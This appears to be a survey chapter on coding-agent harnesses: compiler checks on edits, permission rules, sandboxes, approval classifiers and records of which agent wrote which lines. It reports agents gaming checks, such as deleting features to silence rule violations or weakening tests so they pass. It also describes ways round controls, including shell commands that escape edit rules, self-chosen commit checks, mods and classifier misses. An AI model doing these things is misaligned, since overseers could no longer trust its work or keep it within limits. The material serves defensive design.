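The existing type constrainers cover too little of their languages for ordinary projects. Mündler and colleagues' doesn't support user-defined classes, general imports, or enums, and ChopChop's supports the features needed for only 72 of 809 MBPP exercises. Biagiola and colleagues point out that such constrainers therefore can't run on benchmarks like SWE-bench. They couldn't handle even an agent's edit that imports `load_invoice` from another file.

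The exercises in Mündler and colleagues' tests also differ from edits in form, because the model receives a function header and writes everything after it. In a search-and-replace edit, the new text goes between existing lines, so the constrainer has to use the code on both sides to check whether the whole file can still become valid. To block a typo such as `user.is_amdin`, it would also need the type of `user`, which `invoices.py` doesn't give. A constrainer for Python can't check edits that the model makes with a shell command.

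Most of the models in these studies are small by current standards. Constraints help most where a model makes many formal errors, as Gemma-2-2B did with TOML and DeepSeek-Coder did with an unfamiliar language. Qwen-2.5-32B's unconstrained HumanEval programs already compiled 98% of the time, which left little to gain. Larger models may still make many such errors in rare languages or harder tasks, but none of the three studies tested this. Constraints also slow generation considerably. CodeLlama-13B took 81 milliseconds per token on Nagy and colleagues' hardware, and their unoptimised program added another 107 to 173 milliseconds to check TypeScript.

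Finally, the decoder must read and change the model's probabilities. Anyone who runs an open model can do this. Commercial services generally return only the finished tokens, as Mündler and colleagues noted in 2025, so the company that runs the model would have to build in the constrainer. Some companies already do this for JSON, the data format of most tool calls. That can guarantee that an edit call has a `path`, an `old_str` and a `new_str`, but it only requires `new_str` to be a valid JSON string, not valid code.

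*Generative Compilation* (2026) raises the further drawback that the decoder filters out a token without giving the model any feedback on what was wrong. The paper's method runs the production compiler on unfinished programs and works with models available only through such services.

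## Compiler and linter checks on each edit

A harness can run an ordinary linter or compiler on the changed file after each edit, instead of constraining the model while it writes. If the tool finds a new error, the harness either undoes the edit or reports the error to the model.

### Rejecting an edit or reporting its errors

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an early check that undoes bad edits. After each edit to a Python file, SWE-agent ran the linter flake8 with only eight of its checks switched on, covering syntax errors, wrong indentation, undefined names, duplicate parameter names and unreadable files. If flake8 reported anything, SWE-agent restored the old file and showed the model the error, the edited code and the original code. When the edited code was left out, the model more often sent the same edit again.

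In `invoices.py`, this gate would reject `usr.is_admin`, because nothing defines `usr`. It would accept `user.is_amdin`, because flake8 doesn't know which fields a user has.

Yang and colleagues tested the gate with GPT-4 Turbo on 300 tasks. The agent solved 18.0% of them with the gate, 15.0% with the same edit tool but no gate, and 10.3% with only shell commands for editing. The gate's advantage over the same tool without it was nine tasks, which may be partly due to chance. Failed edits were common at the time, occurring in 51.7% of runs on the full benchmark. After one failed edit, the chance that the model would eventually edit successfully fell from 90.5% to 57.2%.

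More recent harnesses often apply the edit anyway and report the errors. The harness built for the experiments in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs a linter after each edit to a Python file and appends the findings to the tool's result. *openJiuwen* (2026) describes a harness that does this with a language server, so the errors it reports include type errors. The harness ranks the messages, removes duplicates and limits how many it passes on, because a long list would fill the model's context.

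Fan and colleagues didn't vary these checks separately, so they didn't measure what the checks contribute. They did compare the full set of tools with a shell-only version, which had no automatic checks. Models that were good with shell commands still worked well in the shell-only version, at much lower cost. But the two versions also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that such models can do without a linter after every edit.

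### How often agents leave code that doesn't compile

An agent with a shell can run the compiler at any time, but it may not. In *Trellis*, Du, Ou and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models in OpenCode on tasks in C, C++ and TypeScript: two versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3, with 30 and 120 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion.

Depending on the model, 24 to 37% of the attempts that produced a patch introduced at least one compiler error. Of the attempts that introduced errors, 30 to 74% still had compiler errors in the final patch. In some of these, the agent never compiled the affected file after breaking it.

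When agents did repair an error, they used many tokens on small fixes. More than half of the successful repairs changed one to five lines, and in 40 to 60% of cases it was enough to change code inside the originally edited region. Yet the average repair took between 1,900 and 11,500 tokens, because the agent had to read the error message, reason about it, look at the file again and send another edit.

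### How Trellis repairs an edit while the model writes it

Du and colleagues built Trellis to make such repairs before the edit reaches the file. It sits between the harness and the model and uses modified versions of two ordinary compilers, Clang for C and C++ and tsc for TypeScript. Suppose the invoice application is in TypeScript, and the model is replacing the ownership check with this:

```typescript
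const row = db.findInvoice(invoiceId);
const mayRead = row !== null && (row.owner === user.id || user.isAmdin);
if (!mayRead) {
```

Trellis handles the edit as follows.

1. It recognises the beginning of a call to the edit tool. The call gives the path and the old text first, so Trellis can find the place in the file before the model starts on the new text. (Gemma sorts the arguments alphabetically, which would put the new text first, so Trellis renames them for that model.)
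2. It sends the compiler the unchanged beginning of the file, followed by the new text as the model writes it. The model doesn't wait for the compiler and may be a few lines ahead when an error arrives.
3. The compiler marks places where the model could start again, such as the end of a statement. Once the second line is complete, it reports that a user has no field `isAmdin`.
4. Trellis discards the text back to one of the marked places, here the end of the first line, and has the model continue from there. It inserts a comment that warns of the error and blocks the token that completed the failed attempt.
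5. When the model has finished the new text, Trellis sends the compiler the rest of the file and waits for its verdict.

In step 3, the compiler may report an error only if no continuation of the text could remove it. For example, it can't report an unused variable until the variable's scope ends, because a later line might use it. Constrained decoding has to judge every token immediately, but Trellis can wait until the compiler has read enough, so it can use nearly all of the compiler's existing analysis. Adapting each compiler took about 3,500 lines of changes.

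The tsc version breaks the rule in one case. TypeScript lets a later declaration add members to an existing class, so `isAmdin` could still be declared further down. Trellis doesn't allow for this, and in a check on real projects it wrongly rejected two of 2,565 files as a result. Neither compiler accepted any file in which the researchers had planted errors.

The compiler saves copies of its running process as it goes, so that a retry doesn't have to compile the file from the start. Trellis resumes the nearest copy before the restart point and sends it only the text between that copy's position and the restart point. This made whole runs about ten times faster for TypeScript. It made little difference to the total time for C and C++, because Clang is faster than the model.

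### When Trellis gives up

Retrying costs tokens and may not work, so Trellis compares the expected cost of another attempt with the cost of leaving the repair to the agent. Let s stand for what Trellis knows after the attempts so far. For each possible restart point b, it estimates the probability p_b that a retry succeeds and the average number of tokens c_b that a retry uses. H is the number of tokens the agent would probably need to repair the error itself. The lowest expected cost V is then

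V(s) = min{H, min over b of [c_b + (1 − p_b) · E V(s′)]}

where s′ is the situation after the retry has failed, and E V(s′) is the expected cost from there on. Trellis gives up when H is the smallest term. In practice it calculates only two steps ahead and then uses a simpler rule, which is to keep retrying from a point as long as c_b / p_b is below H.

Suppose a retry uses 200 tokens and has a 25% chance of success. Success then takes four retries on average, or 800 tokens. Retrying is worthwhile if the agent would need 1,900 tokens instead. Each failure lowers the estimated chance of success. Once that estimate falls to 10%, retrying is expected to use 2,000 tokens, so Trellis stops.

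Trellis then passes on a version of the model's first attempt and adds the remaining compiler errors to the tool's result. The harness applies the edit despite these errors, but leaves the file unchanged if the edit has introduced a syntax error. Trellis therefore doesn't guarantee that an edited file is free of type errors.

### Results with Trellis

Du and colleagues tested Trellis on 318 tasks from two benchmarks of real bug reports and feature requests, 165 in C or C++ and 153 in TypeScript. Each model attempted every task five times with plain OpenCode and five times with Trellis. The table shows the percentage result for plain OpenCode, followed in brackets by the percentage-point change with Trellis.

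| Model | Files that compile | Projects that build | Tests passed | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 30B | 84.4 (+10.5) | 66.2 (+7.3) | 61.2 (+6.7) | 11.2 (+1.4) |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 88.4 (+5.5) | 71.6 (+3.5) | 65.8 (+3.1) | 21.6 (0) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.3 (+2.7) | 77.8 (+1.7) | 73.4 (+2.0) | 31.3 (+1.3) |

The first column counts only files that the agent changed, each compiled by itself. All the gains in the first three columns are statistically significant, but the changes in tasks resolved are not. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and most attempts that compile still contain a mistake that a compiler can't find. The number of tokens rose slightly, but the increase was statistically significant only for the smallest model.

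These figures don't show how much of the gain comes from restarting the model and how much from telling it about errors. To separate the two, the researchers took points where the smallest model had triggered a repair and continued from each one with and without restarts, giving the agent the compiler's messages in both cases. Restarts raised the share of files that compiled from 73.9% to 81.8% and the share of tests passed from 49.4% to 52.3%, while the average time rose from 151 to 199 seconds. The researchers didn't compare messages alone with plain OpenCode, so a harness that only reports compiler errors might achieve a good part of the improvement with a much simpler design.

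Tests can find mistakes that a compiler misses. *SAFEdit* (Tarshish, Gafniel and colleagues, 2026) ran tests after each edit, turned the failures into short reports and gave the model up to three chances to correct its code. This raised the share of successful edits by 17.4 percentage points. But the same tests decided whether an edit counted as successful, and a user rarely has a complete set of tests for a feature before the agent writes it.

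### Whether stronger models benefit

The gains from Trellis shrink as the baseline improves. Gemma's files already compiled 96.3% of the time, which left little to repair. Du and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models may make fewer errors on such tasks, but note that each repair takes these models more computing time. They expect Trellis to remain useful for rare languages and for stricter checks than those of an ordinary compiler, but they tested neither.

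*Generative Compilation* reports results for stronger models on Rust, a harder language whose compiler also enforces strict memory rules. Its method completes the unfinished program with placeholders so the unmodified compiler can check it. If the compiler finds an error that no continuation could repair, the harness stops the model and has it start again with the error message.

Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.3 Codex, translated C libraries into Rust and wrote small programs with recently changed libraries. Without feedback, 65.9% of their outputs had compiler errors. Feedback after each complete attempt reduced this to 20.7%, and feedback during writing reduced it to 13.1%. For Opus 4.8 on the translation tasks, the three figures were 51.8%, 7.5% and 2.6%. Its translations passed the tests 32.0% of the time without feedback, 61.0% with feedback after each complete attempt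 and 62.3% with feedback during writing.

So even a strong model can write a lot of code that doesn't compile if the language is strict enough. Having a compiler helps it greatly, but getting the errors earlier helps much less. The researchers chose tasks on which compiler errors are frequent, so the effects would probably be smaller for everyday edits in Python or TypeScript.

### Sound changes that pass through broken states

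A rule that every edit must compile can block a correct change. Yang and colleagues noticed this in a SWE-agent run where the model deleted a parameter from a function's header while the body still used it, and flake8 reported an undefined name. If the model meant to remove the parameter, it had to delete all the uses first or make all the changes in one edit. The function was too long for SWE-agent's file viewer to show at once, so only deleting the uses first was practical.

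Sometimes two edits fail the check in either order. Suppose that in a Java version of the invoice application, `loadInvoice` needs a fourth argument that states the reason for the access. The function is in one file and its only caller is in another. Whichever the agent changes first, the call will have the wrong number of arguments, so a gate that compiles the whole project after each edit will reject the change. The agent can still make the change in three edits by adding a second version of the function, updating the caller and then deleting the old version.

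A gate that compiles only the edited file would accept the new function and then the new call. But it would also accept the first edit if the agent forgot to update the caller.

Pressure to remove an error can also lead to a bad repair. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted violations of project rules, such as a forbidden dependency between two parts of a program, in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects. Claude Fable 5.1, the largest of three models tested, reviewed and repaired each change five times without outside help. In 44 of the 125 runs, the violation disappeared because the model had removed the new feature, usually by deleting its file.

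When a checker sold by Wynter's company reported the violations but ignored deletions, the three models still removed the feature in 19, 29 and 17 of 125 runs. When it also flagged deleted files, the numbers fell to 7, 2 and 0. The violations were not compiler errors, but an agent can silence a compiler in the same way, by deleting the call that doesn't compile. With Trellis, the share of tests passed rose along with the share of files that compiled, which suggests that most of its repairs were genuine.

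### Allowing broken states without keeping them

Trellis ignores errors that were in the file before the edit, and errors outside the edited region that involve a name from inside it. The second rule covers the deleted parameter, because the leftover uses are outside the edited header. Neither rule covers a call to a function that the agent hasn't written yet, because that error is inside the edited region. Trellis may then try to repair a sound edit before it gives up and accepts it. An ignored error can also remain in the program if the agent never finishes the change, so the harness still needs a check at the end.

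Another option is to check only when the agent commits. The agent can then work in any order, but it learns of its mistakes late. In *Generative Compilation*, compiler reports averaged 13.8 messages on finished files and 5.5 when the compiler stopped the model early, because one mistake often causes several further errors. A check at the end also can't restore correct work that the agent has since overwritten. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) found five runs in which an agent produced a correct solution and then broke it with a later edit. Saving each version that passed the tests would have preserved all five solutions, but running the tests after every edit can take a lot of time or compute.

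A transaction groups several edits so that either all of them take effect or none do. In *Aegis OS* (2026), each agent works on its own copy of the project, where it may break anything. When it asks to commit, the system merges in other agents' changes and can run a command such as Rust's `cargo check` on the result. If the command fails, the real files stay unchanged and the agent receives the compiler's messages. Both halves of the `loadInvoice` change would pass when checked together. The system also catches a conflict that a text comparison misses, where one agent renames a function while another adds a call to it under the old name.

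The protection depends on the command that checks the edit. In Aegis OS, either a policy or whoever requests the commit can supply this command, so an agent allowed to choose its own could pick one that always succeeds. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that also holds back an agent's changes, but it lets the user decide whether to apply them and doesn't compile anything.

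Transactions fit multi-file changes best, because they allow any intermediate state while keeping broken code out of the real project. A harness can still report compiler errors after each edit and reject the change only if the final result fails the checks.

### Changes made through the shell

Trellis checks calls to the edit tool and two kinds of shell command in which the new text is plainly visible: those that write a block of literal text to a file and those that use `sed` to insert, append or replace whole lines. It doesn't check substitutions such as `sed -i 's/old/new/'`, Git commands that change files, or Python scripts that compute the new text, so about 5 to 10% of file modifications in Du and colleagues' study went unchecked.

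Before each of the model's turns, Trellis compares the files it tracks with those on disk and recompiles any that have changed. But its rules then treat an error introduced through the shell as one that was already there, so Trellis allows it at the next edit. A check on the whole project at commit time would find the error, whichever command caused it.

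## Limits on which files and commands an agent may use

Access control limits which files an agent may change and which commands it may run, regardless of what the new code contains, while compiler and linter checks examine the code itself. Suppose the invoice project has a build configuration that runs all tests before anyone can merge a change. If an agent's edit makes the test in which Bob asks for Alice's invoice fail, the agent can get the tests to pass either by correcting the edit or by weakening the test.

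Projects often protect tests and build configuration because these files determine whether the rest of the code counts as correct. Build configuration also contains commands that run automatically, sometimes with access to passwords. But a project can't simply lock these files, because renaming a function such as `load_invoice` means changing every test that imports it, and a new feature needs new tests.

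### The editor in FML-bench

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. In each task, an agent repeatedly changed a program, ran it and received a score. The scripts that computed the score were in the same repository as the program, so an agent that could edit them could raise its score without improving the program.

All six agents used the same editor. An agent describes a change in words, and the editor calls a language model once to write the patch. The framework then limits the change in several steps.

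1. The editor changes only files on the task's list. The evaluation scripts and the code that loads the data are not on it.
2. A static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, screens the patch. It blocks dangerous shell operations and arbitrary code execution.
3. The framework runs the changed program in an isolated environment where the version history is read-only, so the program can't rewrite old commits or fake the baseline.
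4. After the run, the framework checks that the protected files and the history are intact.
5. If any of these checks fails, the framework records a violation and rolls the change back.

Step 4 is needed because the list in step 1 controls only what the editor writes, and the edited program can write files itself when it runs afterwards. The integrity check examines the files, so it can detect changes made by any program, but only after they happen. Rolling back restores the repository but can't undo effects elsewhere, such as a message the program sent.

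Zou and colleagues say that this design makes tampering with the evaluation code "architecturally impossible". The list of files alone can't guarantee that, because the integrity check would then have nothing to detect. They divide failed runs into timeouts, invalid results and runtime errors, but these categories don't show how often the protections stopped anything.

A short list of editable files works in a benchmark because the benchmark's designers know in advance which files contain the method. A user who asks for a rename in the invoice project may not know that `monitor.py` has to change too. Coding agents therefore usually start with access to the whole project directory, with several layers of restrictions on parts of it.

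| Layer | Who enforces it | Information used | Changes made outside the edit tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path and command rules | The harness | The path or the text of the command | Covered only where the harness recognises the command |
| Hook | A script that the harness starts | The whole tool call | The script sees the command but not everything it will do |
| Approval | A person or a second model | The proposed action, sometimes with the conversation | Covered if the harness asks about the command |
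| Sandbox or read-only file | The operating system | The process and the file it tries to open | Covered for every process inside the sandbox |
| Integrity check | A program that runs afterwards | The state of the files | Covered, but only after the change |
| Protected branch | The server that hosts the project | The account, the commits and the reviews | Covered when somebody pushes the commits |

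### Rules and hooks in Claude Code

In Claude Code, users and administrators write rules that deny an action, ask about it or allow it. A settings file for the invoice project could contain these:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Edit(/.github/**)"],
    "ask": ["Edit(/tests/**)", "Bash(git push *)"],
    "allow": ["Bash(pytest *)"]
  }
}
```

The agent may not edit the `.github` directory, which holds the build configuration. It can run the tests freely, but the user has to approve each edit to a test and each `git push`. According to Anthropic's documentation, deny rules are checked first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. An allow rule for one file in `.github` would have no effect, because the deny rule for the whole directory is checked first.

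The harness enforces these rules, so they hold even if the model ignores its instructions, including those in `CLAUDE.md`, the project's instruction file.

Edit rules cover the built-in file tools, shell commands that Claude Code recognises as file operations (such as `sed`), and output that a command redirects into a file. They don't cover a program that opens files itself. For example, the rule for `pytest` lets the agent run the project's own code, and the harness can't determine from the command which files that code will write. Command rules match only the text of a command, so the same program can run under a differently written command that the rule doesn't match. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around a program.

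A hook, which is a script that Claude Code runs before a tool call, can make finer distinctions than a path rule. It can block the call, force a permission prompt or skip the prompt. For example, a hook could compare the old and new text of an edit to `tests/test_invoices.py` and let the agent add tests but not remove a check. An allow rule can't override a hook that blocks a call, and deny and ask rules still apply to calls that a hook approves.

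Administrators can distribute managed settings that users can't override, and a deny rule at any level overrides an allow rule at any other level. A repository can contain its own settings file, so somebody who downloads a project also downloads its rules. Claude Code applies that file's allow rules only after the user agrees to trust the folder, but it applies the deny and ask rules immediately because they can only restrict the agent. However, on a machine without managed settings or a company login, an installed extension of the kind Anthropic calls a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses, so anyone who installs a mod is trusting its author not to bypass their deny rules.

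### Sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code

A sandbox moves the decision to allow or block an action from the harness to the operating system. A program can open a file for writing only through the operating system, which can deny access regardless of which command started the program.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two settings in Codex. The sandbox mode determines what a command can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must ask the user first. By default, commands on a user's machine can write only to the project directory and temporary directories, and they have no network access. If the agent needs more access, Codex asks the user. A user can also turn off these requests and keep the sandbox, so the agent has to work within the sandbox's limits.

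Codex's default sandbox keeps some directories inside the project read-only, including `.git` and `.codex`. Protecting `.git`, which holds the version history, guards that history much as FML-bench does. It also means the agent can't make a commit without leaving the sandbox, because a commit has to write to `.git`. Protecting `.codex`, which holds Codex's own configuration, stops the agent from changing its own settings. The default sandbox doesn't distinguish `tests` from the rest of the project, so a script that is allowed to rewrite `invoices.py` can rewrite the tests too.

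Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. When a user turns it on, Claude Code adds the paths from the permission rules to the sandbox's configuration, so the rule against editing `.github` also applies to a script that opens files itself.

A sandbox takes work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that each new capability must be configured and that any task requiring the network or the wider machine breaks the isolation. Installing a library is a common example. Allowing exceptions for such tasks makes the agent more useful but weakens the sandbox.

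### Whether people read what they approve

Approval by a person is the most flexible layer, because a person can judge whether an action fits the request, but it depends on the person paying attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans the model presents for whole tasks, which suggests that they examine a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones.

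Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work through a coding task, and in each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

These numbers support a product that Anthropic sells, and the testers had no project of their own to lose. Developers at work may be more careful. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, is consistent with the numbers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did so more often than those who didn't. The answers are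 self-reported and the sample isn't representative, but they show that reviewing code carefully and approving actions carefully are different habits.

### A second model as the reviewer

Both companies now offer the option of having a model review approval requests instead of a person. OpenAI says that in Codex this changes the reviewer but not the sandbox's limits. The model reviews only requests that already need approval, and if it fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

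Claude Code's version, auto mode, became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, and later releases extended this to all plans. The harness first applies the user's rules. It then allows read-only actions and most file edits inside the project directory, and sends nearly everything else to a classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

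The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't sway the classifier, and hostile text in a file can't reach it directly. But this also means the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from, such as the name of a job the agent is trying to cancel.

Under this order, neither a person nor the classifier reviews the administrator change to `load_invoice` before it is made. Anthropic reasons that users can review such edits later through version control. Ordinary edits to tests inside the project also skip the classifier. Its published default rules forbid removing a test that guards access control, but that rule can apply only when the change is made in a way the classifier reviews, such as through a shell command. A team that wants a person to see every edit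 to a test still needs the ask rule above.

In the study with the testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. An earlier version did somewhat worse on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions Anthropic had collected in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 normal tool calls. The fast first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the real cases but blocked 8.5% of normal calls, so Anthropic added a slower second stage that blocked fewer normal calls but let more unauthorised actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

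Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifier is arguably a step back for somebody who checks every action carefully. It also found that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

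### Permissions that are too broad

People who tire of permission prompts often write a rule that removes them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python with any arguments, which has much the same effect. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these percentages are of all users or only of those with a rule. Auto mode ignores these broad rules while it is on, because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier.

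A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission prompts. Deny rules still apply in that mode, so a project with such rules keeps part of its protection.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of 6,145 agent configuration files from public repositories declared any limit on permissions, compared with 33% of the files that configure GitHub's automatic builds. Madatha calls the result only indicative, because his program for detecting such declarations was fragile and found just 31 true cases. Many agent configuration files also contain only instructions for the model, and a project may set its limits elsewhere. Claude Code, for example, keeps its permission rules in a separate settings file.

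### Protected branches and required reviewers

The last layer is on the server that hosts the shared project. Most teams release their software from one main branch, or line of development, in Git. The server can protect that branch by refusing direct pushes and accepting a change only after the tests have passed and another person has approved it. Some hosts can also require approval from specific people for changes to certain files, such as everything in `tests` and `.github`.

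Like a compiler check at commit time, this protection also covers changes made through the shell. It holds even if the user has switched off every prompt on their own machine. This matters more now than when auto mode was new, because the classifier used to block pushes straight to the main branch but now allows them by default and leaves the server to reject them.

The server identifies users by their accounts, so if an agent pushes with the user's credentials, the server treats the commits as the user's own. If the agent has a separate account without administrator rights, the server can apply stricter rules to it and count the user's review as a review by someone other than the author.

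A required reviewer sees the whole change at once, which fits the evidence that people examine large decisions more closely than single prompts. But the reviewer sees only the code, and Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code the agent submits.

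## Recording which agent changed which lines, and why

Suppose a colleague approves the administrator change to `load_invoice` and merges it. A year later, someone investigating a leak of invoices wants to know where `and not user.is_admin` came from. `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line of a file. For line 6 of `invoices.py`, it shows a commit by Dana, who was running the agent.

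The commit doesn't show that a model wrote the new condition, which model wrote it, or what Dana asked for. It also omits the files the agent read, the first call that the harness refused, and any changes Dana made to the model's text before committing it. The harness had most of this information during the session. To keep it, a project can add a line to the commit message, store a separate attribution record, or save the session.

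### Commit trailers

A trailer is a line at the end of a commit message that consists of a name, a colon and a value:

```
Let administrators open any invoice

Assisted-by: ExampleAgent:coder-2
Signed-off-by: Dana Ruiz
```

The Linux kernel project has used two tags, `Signed-off-by` and `Assisted-by`. A contributor uses `Signed-off-by` to certify the right to submit the code. `Assisted-by` named the agent, the model version and any special analysis tools. It entered the kernel's documentation in early 2026, and on 8 October the kernel's maintainers agreed to drop it (Linux Stans, *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains*, 2026).

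The main reason was that few people used the tag. Of 18,533 changes in the Linux 7.3 development cycle, 1,884 carried it, about 10%. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. That figure counts contributors rather than changes, but the real share of AI-assisted changes was almost certainly well above 10%. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others left the tag out on purpose, partly because they feared a backlash. One developer pointed out on the kernel's mailing list that a maintainer who suspects an omission can't prove it.

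The maintainers also disagreed about what the tag should contain. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed shortening it to `Assisted-by: LLM`, arguing that model names advertised proprietary software companies for free and added little useful information. But an auditor would need the model's name to find all the code written by a version later found to be faulty. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches.

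Kernel developer Laurent Pinchart objected to dropping the tag without a replacement, arguing that a rule makes the project's expectations clear even if some people ignore it. Linus Torvalds replied that the project expects people to understand their code, whichever tools they use. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported on 16 October that the patch removing the requirement had not yet been merged. The Linux kernel documentation's current guidance, *AI Coding Assistants*, has no section on the tag. It still forbids AI agents to add `Signed-off-by` and makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code.

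A poster in *Bad example?*, a thread on the Fedora Linux forum, says that Kubernetes doesn't allow `Assisted-by` in commit messages and instead asks for the disclosure in the description of the pull request, the page where reviewers discuss a change. That description is stored on the hosting service, so someone who has only a copy of the Git repository can't see it.

A commit trailer that credits a model shows that somebody declared the model's help, but a missing trailer doesn't show that no model was used. If the harness adds the trailer automatically, nobody has to remember it, but the user can still delete it. The trailer also applies to the whole commit, so it can't show which of the changed lines the model wrote.

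### Agent Trace

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft specification for records that identify individual lines. Several other companies and projects, including Cloudflare, Vercel and OpenCode, support it, as Cognition (2026) announced in January. For the administrator change, a record could look like this, with invented names and hashes:

```json
{
  "version": "0.1",
  "id": "7d0c1f52-3b8e-4a61-9c57-2e6f0a94b813",
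  "timestamp": "2026-09-14T10:02:31Z",
  "vcs": {
    "type": "git",
    "revision": "4f1d2c9be07a65d8130fe2b94c7a8d1e56f30b92"
  },
  "tool": { "name": "example-agent", "version": "1.4.0" },
  "files": [{
    "path": "invoices.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "file:///srv/sessions/81.jsonl",
      "contributor": { "type": "mixed", "model_id": "example/coder-2" },
      "ranges": [{
        "start_line": 6,
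        "end_line": 6,
        "content_hash": "murmur3:5c0e71ad"
      }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The `vcs` field names the commit, and the line numbers refer to the file in that commit. The `url` points to the conversation that produced the lines. The record doesn't contain the user's request or the tool calls, so if somebody deletes the conversation, the reason for the edit is lost. The `content_hash` is a hash of the text in the range, which helps a tool find the text after it has moved.

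A contributor can be `human`, `ai`, `mixed` or `unknown`. `mixed` covers both AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI edited. Line 6 is `mixed` by this definition because a person wrote the original ownership check and the model changed part of it. A tool that detects only that the agent replaced line 6 may well label it `ai` instead. For an access check, which words came from whom and whether the person or the model edited last matter more than the label, which doesn't record either.

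To find out who wrote a line, a reader runs `git blame` to get the commit, looks up the record for that commit and file, and searches it for a range that contains the line. The specification describes the last step as finding "the range containing line N", which works only if the line hasn't moved. If somebody has since added an import at the top of the file, the check is now on line 7, but the record still refers to line 6. The reader has to search for the line's number in the original commit, which Git can report.

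Deleted code is harder to record. The specification counts a deletion as a contribution, but a deleted line has no number in the new version of the file. If the agent had removed the ownership check, the record could list `invoices.py` but could not give a line range for the missing lines. The diff would still show the deletion, but not who made it.

Much of the record is optional, even the contributor. A valid record can also omit the commit, and then nobody can tell which version of the file its line numbers refer to. The draft's own examples would fail a strict check against its schema, because they use the version number `0.1.0` and the schema accepts only numbers such as `0.1`.

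Cursor says that code an agent changes with a script should still count as the agent's, and suggests comparing the files before and after the script runs. That would cover edits made with `sed`, but the specification leaves the comparison to each tool. It also doesn't specify where to store the records or what to do when Git's history changes. *Agent Trace* (2026), an April assessment by the consultancy Thoughtworks, reports early interest from teams that need better traceability.

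### Entire's checkpoints

Entire is a tool that records agents' sessions and stores the data inside Git. Danjou describes its open-source code in *How Entire Works Under the Hood*. He had Claude Code explain the code to him, so his account is partly based on a model's interpretation. If Dana had used Entire for the administrator change, it would have worked as follows.

1. When Dana turns Entire on, it adds hooks for several points in a session to Claude Code's settings.
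2. Each time Dana submits a prompt, a hook compares the files with the last checkpoint, before the agent starts work. Entire counts any differences as Dana's own edits.
3. While the agent works, Claude Code writes every message, tool call and result to a transcript file.
4. When the agent finishes its turn, another hook reads the transcript. It extracts Dana's prompts, the paths in calls to the editing tools, the number of tokens used, and the agent's last message, which serves as a summary.
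5. Entire saves a snapshot of the project on a shadow branch, a local branch separate from the one Dana is working on. It builds the snapshot in memory, so her files don't change.
6. When Dana commits, Entire adds a trailer such as `Entire-Checkpoint: a3b2c4d5e6f7` to the message. It copies the transcript and the other data to a separate metadata branch and deletes the shadow branch.
7. When Dana pushes her code, Entire pushes the metadata branch too.

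The trailer links the two branches, so an investigator can start from the commit on line 6, look up the checkpoint, read Dana's request and see the call that failed because it found two matches.

Entire also calculates how much of a commit the agent wrote. Danjou's example lists 150 agent lines, 25 lines that a person added and ten that a person modified, and gives the agent's share as 85.7%. That is 150 divided by 175, so the ten modified lines don't seem to affect the result. If a person adds lines to a file and then removes some, Entire assumes that they removed their own lines first. If Dana adds five lines to `invoices.py` and then deletes five of the agent's, Entire would count the agent's five as still there.

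The method in step 2 also depends on a complete checkpoint. According to Danjou, Entire uses calls to the editing tools to identify which files the agent modified. If the agent changes a file with `sed`, the checkpoint could miss the change, and Entire would attribute it to Dana at the next prompt. The transcript would still contain the `sed` command, so a careful reader could correct the mistake. Neither Danjou nor Cursor's specification gives a measured error rate for attribution. One of the specification's examples includes a `confidence` of 0.95, but the specification doesn't define how to calculate it.

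### Diff, edit operations or full session

A project has to decide whether to keep the final diff, the sequence of edit operations or the full session, because people can use each to answer different questions.

| Record | Question it answers | What it leaves out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final diff | How does the new version differ from the old one? | The request, failed attempts and intermediate versions | Nothing beyond the commit |
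| Sequence of edit operations | What did the agent change, in what order, and which calls failed? | The request and what the agent had read | The old and new text of every edit |
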